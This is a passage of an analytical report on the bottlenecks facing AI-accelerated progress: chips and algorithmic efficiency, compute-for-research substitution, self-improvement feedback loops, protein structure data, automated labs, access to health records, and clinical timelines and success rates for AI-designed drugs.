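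If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the gains would make up for losing half of all chips in about nine months. It would take 20 months at the low end of the range and four months at the high end. These gains apply to work of a fixed quality. Companies often use them to run bigger models that reason for longer, so the number of workers at the best available quality grows more slowly.

The number of chips is growing as well. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure. Combined with the efficiency gains, that growth would multiply the number of AI workers of a given quality by about eight each year. A memory shortage slows the growth in computing capacity but not the efficiency gains, at least as long as researchers can keep finding better algorithms.

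### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Finding better algorithms also takes chips. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, and an idea that helps a small model sometimes fails on a large one. Even if AI models could do the researchers' thinking, a limited supply of chips for experiments might still hold back progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace computing in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one firm in one year. They then looked at how the firms responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In a model where firms keep costs down,

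$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers.

This first specification gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers good substitutes. The second assumes that firms need experiments close to the size of their largest models, so K becomes the number of such experiments they can run. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

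A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models need 100 times as much of it, and firms use 100 times as much per researcher. If the input is raw computing, σ is 2, because use per researcher rose 100-fold when the price fell 10-fold. If the input is large experiments, each one now needs 100 times the computing, so it costs 10 times as much relative to wages. Firms still run the same number per researcher, so σ is 0. Computing takes a larger share of firms' spending under both measures, but the price of the input falls under the first and rises under the second.

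| Data used | σ, raw computing | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every check, but the 0.89 in the last row is slightly below 1. With that measure of prices, even the first specification no longer shows that computing and researchers are substitutes.

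The second column has a more serious problem because the firms don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending was 1 to 3 in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the estimate near zero comes partly from the assumption. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may count different things, but they show how little outsiders know about this input.

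There is also some evidence against the first column. If raw computing were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the regression should not change σ, but it lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero. The data don't settle the question, but they do show that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. A better AI researcher might predict the behaviour of a large model from a test a thousandth of its size. If that ability keeps improving, experiments on large models become less of a bottleneck.

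Even if research labor could easily substitute for computing power, AI research would still depend on chips, because AI researchers run on them. A company that uses half its chips to run AI researchers has only the other half for experiments and training.

### The feedback loops

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. They ask when it would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of people and chips stays fixed. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and the loop has to be strong enough to overcome that, so fully automating AI research would not guarantee an acceleration.

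The condition for it is a product of three numbers:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI researchers. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. The last number measures how much capability rises as algorithms improve, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its value is 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

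The middle number is the extra research effort that comes from one more point of capability, and nobody has measured it well. When the first ratio is 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles just to keep up the pace. Each doubling of efficiency comes with 4.5 points of capability, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a later company survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. If that entire gain came with the 16 points, each point added about 9%. Reaching 15% per point would require a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure an overestimate, because the engineers were judging their own productivity. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough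 to sustain themselves, although they seem to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate of threefold a year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. With tenfold progress and everything else unchanged, the first number rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would already be enough. The threshold could also be higher than calculated, because research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

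Each part of the loop can also weaken. People may still have to choose which ideas are worth testing, or there may be too few chips for experiments, for AI researchers or for training. Good data may run short. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that training needs, in which case progress would spurt and then slow until AI started to improve the rest.

In another feedback loop, a more capable model earns more revenue, which the company can spend on more chips and data. The memory shortage weakens this loop for several years. As with gas turbines, companies can outbid one another for accelerators without adding much to the total supply.

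Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of capability combines. AI can learn to do more research tasks, or it can do tasks it already knows with less computing. An acceleration needs both, because work that only people can do limits the pace if AI doesn't learn new tasks, and a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49%, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, which are decisive in Whitfill and Wu's second specification.

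Fast progress alone doesn't show that AI self-improvement sustains itself. In the basic model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more chips or researchers speed up AI development without changing whether each gain leads to a larger one later. The time it takes to build the next AI model also limits how fast the gains can grow. If each generation's gain is 1.5 times the previous one and each generation takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many chips a company buys.

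### What Anthropic measures inside the company

Anthropic, which uses AI in its own research, reports that the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

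A broader index divides Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it rated individual tasks.

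Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and the 26% figure helps explain why. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and without supervision, staff would still have to do the other 74%, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as in the 100-day project. The total effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, but supervision and waiting for experiments reduce it. To double the pace through automation alone, Claude would have to completely take over half of the work. If large experiments are as essential as Whitfill and Wu's second specification implies, Anthropic would also need enough chips to run twice as many of them.

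## AlphaFold, automated laboratories and closed health records

AI researchers run their experiments on chips, but biologists and chemists need cells, reagents and instruments for theirs. AI models for biology and chemistry learn from the results of these laboratory experiments. A model can lack data because nobody has done the experiments, or because the people who hold the results don't share them.

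### Fifty years of protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the order of the amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape takes an experiment, such as growing the protein into a crystal and working out where its atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

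DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they have solved. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to Burley's *Economics of Biodata Archiving*. It reached 10,000 in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014. Macs in Chemistry's *PDB reaches a quarter of a million structures* gives a recent count of 250,741, with 20,000 deposited in 2025.

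Repeating all this work would cost more than $20 billion, according to *Impact*, a page by RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch. The estimate is rough because it multiplies 200,000 structures by an assumed average of $100,000. At that average, the structures added in 2025 cost about $2 billion. Looking after the data costs about 1% as much as determining the structures, according to the review *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*.

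During training, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted shape and the measured one. DeepMind also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The model still needed known structures to learn how to turn these hints into the positions of atoms. BioRN quotes John Jumper, who led the team, as saying that "public data were essential to the development of AlphaFold".

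The data has proved useful many times over. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that AlphaFold's database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand for each structure solved by experiment. Other models now design new proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* describes a test in which Claude used existing open-source design and folding models to create proteins that attach to a chosen target. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 worked.

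Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 35.1% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs succeeded in its best mode, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A laboratory has to test eight designs for each one that works at a rate of 12.5%, but only about three at 35%. In this case, better AI reduced the physical work as well as the thinking, although a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being an approved drug.

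### Why models of whole cells do worse

Biologists would like a similar model of the cell that predicts how it responds to a drug or a genetic change. Developers have trained models on data about which genes are active in tens of millions of undisturbed cells, but much less data exists on how cells respond to such changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million possible pairs, and the effect of changing a pair can differ between a liver cell and a neuron.

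Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models on this kind of problem. In one test, the models had to predict how the activity of other genes changes when researchers switch on two genes at once. The data covered 124 pairs. The simple method just added up the effects of the two genes:

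$$\hat{y}_{AB}=y_A+y_B$$

Here y_A and y_B are the measured changes, on a logarithmic scale, after switching on gene A or gene B alone, and ŷ_AB is the predicted change after switching on both. The formula assumes that the genes never interact, and a model of the cell is supposed to improve on that assumption. None of the seven models beat the formula. When predicting the effect of a gene that was not changed in their training data, the models did not consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average effect of the other genes.

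The scoring may explain part of this. Most genes barely react to any one change, so a method that predicts small changes gets a low average error even if it misses the few genes that matter. But the comparison also suggests that the models lack data. The linear model improved only slightly when given what other models had learned from undisturbed cells, and improved more with data from cells that researchers had disturbed. If that holds more widely, cell models need many more experiments that disturb cells, and training a bigger model on the existing data would help less.

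### How an automated laboratory works

Laboratories can run more experiments by letting AI choose them and robots carry them out. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, performs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined field. The software predicts which experiment would be most useful, robots run it, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. King's robot Adam worked this way on yeast genes in the 2000s, and its successor Eve did the same for early drug discovery.

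Researchers recently connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to cut the cost of a process that makes protein without growing living cells for each batch. The process mixes an extract of broken-up cells with DNA and a few dozen possible ingredients, such as salts and sugars. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

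GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each, in four copies. A program rejected any design that the robots could not make. Only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds turned out to have serious design errors. People still did much of the rest:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Writing the robots' instructions | Ginkgo staff |
| Making the cell extract | Ginkgo staff |
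| Preparing and loading ingredients | Ginkgo staff |
| Mixing, incubating and measuring | Robots |
| Analysing results and planning the next round | GPT-5 |
| Retesting the best mixtures in tubes | Ginkgo staff |

The record low price comes from the tubes in the last row, which staff tested by hand. The same mixture made less than a tenth as much protein in the robots' small plates, probably because it got less oxygen there. Another mixture, almost as cheap in tubes, did much better in the plates.

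It's also hard to tell how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. Extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new reactions used fixed, smaller amounts of both, which accounts for most of the drop in cost per litre, from $1,676 to about $1,280. The rest of the saving comes from a 27% higher yield. GPT-5 found mixtures that gave this yield with less extract, but staff also improved the extract and the DNA before the third-last round. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. The biggest improvement followed these changes, so nobody can separate their effects.

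The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, but a reaction usually takes 20 hours, so the biology accounted for little of the time. More robots and faster preparation could shorten the rounds considerably before the reaction became the bottleneck. Smith and colleagues write that materials now cost more than staff in such laboratories, so each experiment still costs money even if AI designs it for free.

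The results may not carry over to other products. The team tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, and the mixture produced six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also notes that handling reagents and improving protocols required human oversight.

### When the measurement is the weak step

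A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials. Software picks a compound that calculations predict to be stable, robots mix and heat powders, and an X-ray instrument checks the product. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the same data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had found no new materials. In the predicted materials, different elements were arranged in an orderly pattern. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the elements had probably mixed at random, which would make the product a known material. The software that interpreted the X-ray data had not detected the difference.

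The robots did make the samples at the reported speed. But if a chemist has to spend an hour checking each result, faster robots soon produce more samples than the chemists can check. Unchecked results can also do harm as training data, because the next model learns their errors.

### Whether AI can teach laboratory skills

AI could help with the manual steps by guiding people who lack training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

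These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the difference means nothing by itself. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices from the models of mid-2025, but not a moderate one. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may help novices more. Practice could still matter more than instructions for steps that depend on a steady hand or on noticing that something looks wrong.

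### An enzyme system in public data

Sometimes the data already exists and nobody has looked at it closely enough. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found such a case in viruses that infect bacteria. Claude noticed another gene and a long row of repeated DNA next to the gene for an enzyme that makes DNA copies of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

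About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and used about 216 million tokens. They gathered more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked 20 candidates for closer study. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says this would take an expert weeks or months. If an expert would need 40 working days, Claude used about 5 million tokens for each day of expert work, which is in the upper half of the range used above to estimate how many AI workers a data centre can run.

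The virus genome had been public since 2021, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Its discoverers had described the enzyme but not the repeats. Anthropic also tested how easily its models spot the repeats. With the DNA pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models found them in at least 90% of attempts. When the models got the same DNA in files, with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a long enough stretch.

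Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude did this alone. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports him as saying that he found the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them since. He also says his group identified the related RNA more than a year ago, using the same published experiment that Anthropic later relied on. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a paper to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

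Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Outsiders can't check this because the training data is private. The pasted-DNA test suggests that a model can find the repeats without inside knowledge, but all seven models tested were Anthropic's. Repeating the test with other companies' models would give better evidence. Even if Anthropic is right, "four years against 21 hours" is a poor measure of the speed-up, because the Copenhagen group was studying the enzymes, not just searching for them.

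Both teams still need experiments to find out what ART does. Anthropic's scientists, who do all the laboratory work themselves, have confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or uses those molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*.

Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models. If more researchers stop trusting AI companies with their unpublished work, the companies could lose access to data they can't get elsewhere.

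### The NHS records that a model may not use

Foresight, a model built by researchers at University College London and King's College London, is a case where the data existed but permission to use it was in doubt. The model uses patients' medical histories to predict what is likely to happen to them next. The researchers trained it on records of about 57 million people in England, with names and other identifying details removed. The data stayed inside a secure system run by NHS England, which manages the public health service.

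King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced the pilot on 7 May 2025. NHS England paused it within about a month. General practitioners (family doctors) had provided some of the data for research on Covid-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said that nobody had told it about the AI model. The committee questioned whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. It also asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator, as RCGP (2025) reports.

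GPs are legally responsible for how others use their patients' records, so they complained about permission rather than a leak. The researchers had restricted Foresight to questions about Covid-19 and believed that data rules relaxed during the pandemic covered it, according to ICT&health's *Foresight revolutionaire AI of privacy debacle*. The dispute is over whether training a model that could predict almost any illness counts as Covid research if its users ask only about Covid. A conventional study ends with a published result, but hospitals could later use a trained model for other purposes.

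In July 2026, more than a year after the pause, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still listed the project as paused. Neither better AI nor more chips would have shortened that wait. The health records already exist, whereas the structures in the PDB had to be determined by experiment, so a decision to allow the records' use could take effect quickly.

Permission to use this data would not have given the researchers everything they wanted. Richard Dobson, one of their leaders, called the data "broad but shallow" and hoped to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. These would probably improve the predictions, but it is harder to remove clues to a patient's identity, particularly from notes, so doctors and patients have more reason to object.

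The wider dispute continues. In May 2026, after reports that a new law would require GPs and hospitals to share patient data, the BMA (2026) complained that the government had not involved the association's GP committee in deciding who could access a planned single patient record, or for what purposes.

### Data that companies keep

Drug companies have large private collections of protein structures and failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, but they are useful for training because a model needs to learn what doesn't work. Each company would gain if all the others shared their data, but sharing its own helps its rivals. Structural biologists largely avoided this problem because scientific journals require authors to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB).

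Companies can partly overcome the limits of closed data by training a shared model without pooling their data. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model, which a coordinator combines. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies have joined a project that uses this method to improve OpenFold3, an open-source counterpart to AlphaFold. The method protects the data better than sharing it directly would, but it works only if the companies record their experiments in compatible ways, and outside researchers still can't check the data for errors.

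Some companies do publish their data. Adaptyv Bio tested Claude's protein designs in its automated laboratory and is releasing the designs and measurements with Anthropic. Both companies benefit from the publicity, and neither depends on keeping those proteins secret. A drug company that has spent years on one target has much more to lose by publishing.

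## New drugs, from AI-designed molecule to approved medicine

An early step in making a medicine is finding a molecule that attaches to a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that change what the protein does, test the best ones in cells and animals, and choose one as a candidate for human trials. Phase I trials mainly test safety, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials are the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and phase III trials check the result in hundreds or thousands more. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

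AI has saved the most time before the first human trial. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the industry usually takes 2.5 to 4 years from starting a project to nominating a drug candidate, while the company itself averages 13 months. For the later stages, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages for 2011–2020.

| Stage | Typical time | What takes the time |
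|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 2.5–4 years | Mostly thinking, plus laboratory tests |
| Preparing for the first human trial | About 1 year | Animal tests, manufacturing, permission |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Watching how volunteers react to rising doses |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Finding patients and waiting for them to respond |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | The same, with more patients and longer treatment |
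| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Reading the evidence and asking questions |

The one-year figure for preparation is a rough estimate from Insilico's best-known project. The last four rows add up to 10.5 years, and those stages have not been getting shorter. Clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) attributes this to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between trials. The IQVIA Institute found that those gaps grew by three months.

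About 10% of the drug candidates that enter phase I trials are eventually approved. For cancer drugs, the success rate is below 5%, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the cost of a new drug at more than $1–2 billion, with about 75% of it spent on candidates that fail. Since 1950, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending has halved roughly every nine years, even though chemists and biologists now have far better tools.

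### Rentosertib

Insilico developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. The company's AI software ranked a protein called TNIK as the best target. Cancer researchers already knew of TNIK, but nobody had linked it to fibrosis. A second AI system then generated molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Insilico had a drug candidate about 18 months after finding the target. Human trials started about 30 months after the project began. A phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found no serious problems.

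In the phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

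The difference is about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 245 ml, so the difference could be due to chance. The measurements are also noisy. In two of the 71 patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 ml between the screening visit and the start of treatment, five times the drug's apparent effect. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The results justified a larger trial but did not show that rentosertib works.

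That bigger trial, a phase III, has started. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after its start "under favorable conditions", which would mean 2029 or 2030.

### Other candidates and failures

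The AI-designed drug closest to approval is probably zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase III trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking the drug saw their skin improve by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the application for review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

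BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that over 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. Both drugs block the protein TYK2, an approach already known to help against psoriasis. Zasocitinib therefore suggests that software can help chemists design a better molecule for a proven target, but unlike rentosertib, it doesn't test whether AI can find new targets. It's also unclear how much credit AI deserves, since Nimbus relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules.

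A third candidate, Generate:Biomedicines' asthma antibody GB-0895, entered phase III in December 2025, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' survey *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). The survey also lists many failures. The British company Exscientia designed DSP-1181 with a Japanese partner in less than 12 months of early research, instead of the usual 4.5 years. The drug entered human trials in January 2020, and the partner dropped it after phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 was safe in 91 adults but did not reduce itching or inflammation. Schrödinger stopped testing a cancer drug in 2025 after it killed two patients in phase I.

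Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, set up Isomorphic Labs to build on AlphaFold. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not tested a drug in people by mid-2026. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had moved the expected start of trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

### Success rates by phase

Most claims about success rates go back to a 2024 analysis from the Boston Consulting Group. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed phase I and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In phase II, about 40% succeeded. The consultants put the historical phase II rate at about 40% as well, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a current industry average of 29%. It also notes that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four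 successes in ten would fit a true rate anywhere between about 17% and 69%.

Phase I mostly tests the molecule, whereas phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but not yet at choosing targets. Andreas Bender and colleagues doubt that AI is good even at designing molecules, pointing out that most AI companies have worked on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Nobody can tell how much AI contributed without comparing these drugs to drugs designed without AI for the same targets.

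IQVIA (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. It covers only small drug companies and compares their AI-enabled programmes with programmes that did not use AI. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I, which IQVIA considers a real advantage. The rate is lower than in the 2024 analysis, perhaps because "AI-enabled" covers more drugs than "AI-discovered", or because the early companies were lucky. The comparison matches companies by type and size but does not match drugs by target, so Bender's objection still applies.

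Evidence from phase II is still limited. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 conference analysis of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase I and eight had completed phase II. Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that an AI-assisted candidate still has the usual 8–12% chance of approval. That estimate is mostly an extrapolation, because so few of these drugs have finished phase III.

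### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose discovery takes three years, preparation one year, and trials and review 10.5 years, for a total of 14.5 years. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive after 11.5 years, 21% sooner. If discovery took 13 months, Insilico's average, the total would fall by nearly two years, or 13%.

Faster discovery also produces more drug candidates, but the supply of patients, hospitals and funding for trials stays the same. If trials are already the bottleneck, each drug arrives earlier, but the number of new drugs per year hardly changes.

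Doubling the chance that a candidate works yields twice as many medicines from the same number of candidates, but no single drug arrives sooner. At a 10% success rate, companies test ten candidates for each approved drug and nine fail, while at 20% they test five and four fail. If an approved drug costs $2 billion to develop, of which failures account for $1.5 billion, going from nine failures to four cuts the total to about $1.2 billion.

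How much this saves depends on which phase AI makes candidates more likely to pass. The table assumes that 50% of candidates pass phase I, 30% pass phase II and 67% pass phase III and review, so 10% pass overall. The last three columns show how many trials companies need for each approved drug, assuming one trial per candidate in each phase.

| Assumption | Overall success | Phase I trials | Phase II trials | Phase III trials |
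|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates | 10% | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 75% pass phase I | 15% | 6.7 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 60% pass phase II | 20% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Raising phase I success to IQVIA's 75% would cut the number of phase I trials needed per approved drug by a third. It wouldn't reduce the number of later trials, which are larger and cost more, because the same share of candidates would still fail in phase II. Doubling phase II success would halve the number of trials needed in both phase I and phase II. Safer molecules, the improvement best supported by the evidence, are therefore worth much less than better targets, an improvement the evidence doesn't yet show.

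### Biology, review and the rest

Rentosertib's schedule shows how little of the time in trials is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond. The first patient joined the phase IIa trial in June 2023, and the last one finished in August 2024. Each patient's treatment lasted 12 weeks, but the trial took 14 months because recruiting patients took nine months. Another 25 months passed before the first phase III patient took the drug.

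If approval comes in 2029 or 2030, it will be 75 to 87 months after June 2023. Treating the last patient in each of the two trials accounts for about 15 of those months, and a review of average length adds 16. The remaining 44 to 56 months, about 60% of the total, go to finding patients, analysing results, raising money and preparing the next trial. AI might shorten some of this work, for example by searching hospital records for suitable patients or drafting documents. But patients still have to agree to take part, and hospitals need staff to look after them.

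The Covid-19 vaccines show how much a determined effort can shorten these delays. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation, so a perfect AI designer would have saved at most two days.

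Moderna saved time by overlapping the stages. It started phase II at the end of May and phase III on 27 July, long before the phase II participants had finished. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators read the data as it arrived. Participants still needed two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Researchers then had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. In Moderna's trial of 30,000 people, 196 did, 185 of them in the placebo group.

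Most drugs can't follow this schedule. Infections were so common in late 2020 that Moderna's vaccine trial produced an answer within months, whereas trials of drugs for lung scarring take longer because the scarring progresses slowly. Researchers had also spent years on similar vaccines before the pandemic. Moderna first received emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than full approval, and didn't receive full approval until January 2022.

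Overlapping phases is also expensive when most drugs fail. If companies started phase III for every candidate in phase II, they would start five phase III trials for each approved drug instead of 1.5. If AI doubled the phase II success rate, the five would fall to 2.5. A company that trusts its predictions can afford to overlap more, so better targets could indirectly save years as well as money.

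### What regulators have changed

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Companies would have to explain what question they use a model to answer, how much a decision depends on the model and how they tested it. The draft does not cover drug discovery, so an AI-designed molecule goes through the same trials as any other.

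In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to replace many animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue, starting with antibody drugs. Eliminating the entire year of preparation for human trials would shorten development by only 7%. The larger benefit would come if tests on human tissue predicted drug failures better than tests on mice do.

The FDA has also tried to speed up approval. Since June 2025, it has offered some companies a one-to-two-month review of drugs it considers national priorities, instead of the usual 10 to 12 months. Cutting the average 1.3 years of review to two months would shorten development by about 8%. In February 2026, the agency's leaders said that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough, where the FDA had long expected two. Dropping the second trial frees patients and money for other trials, but saves little time for companies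 that would otherwise run both at once.

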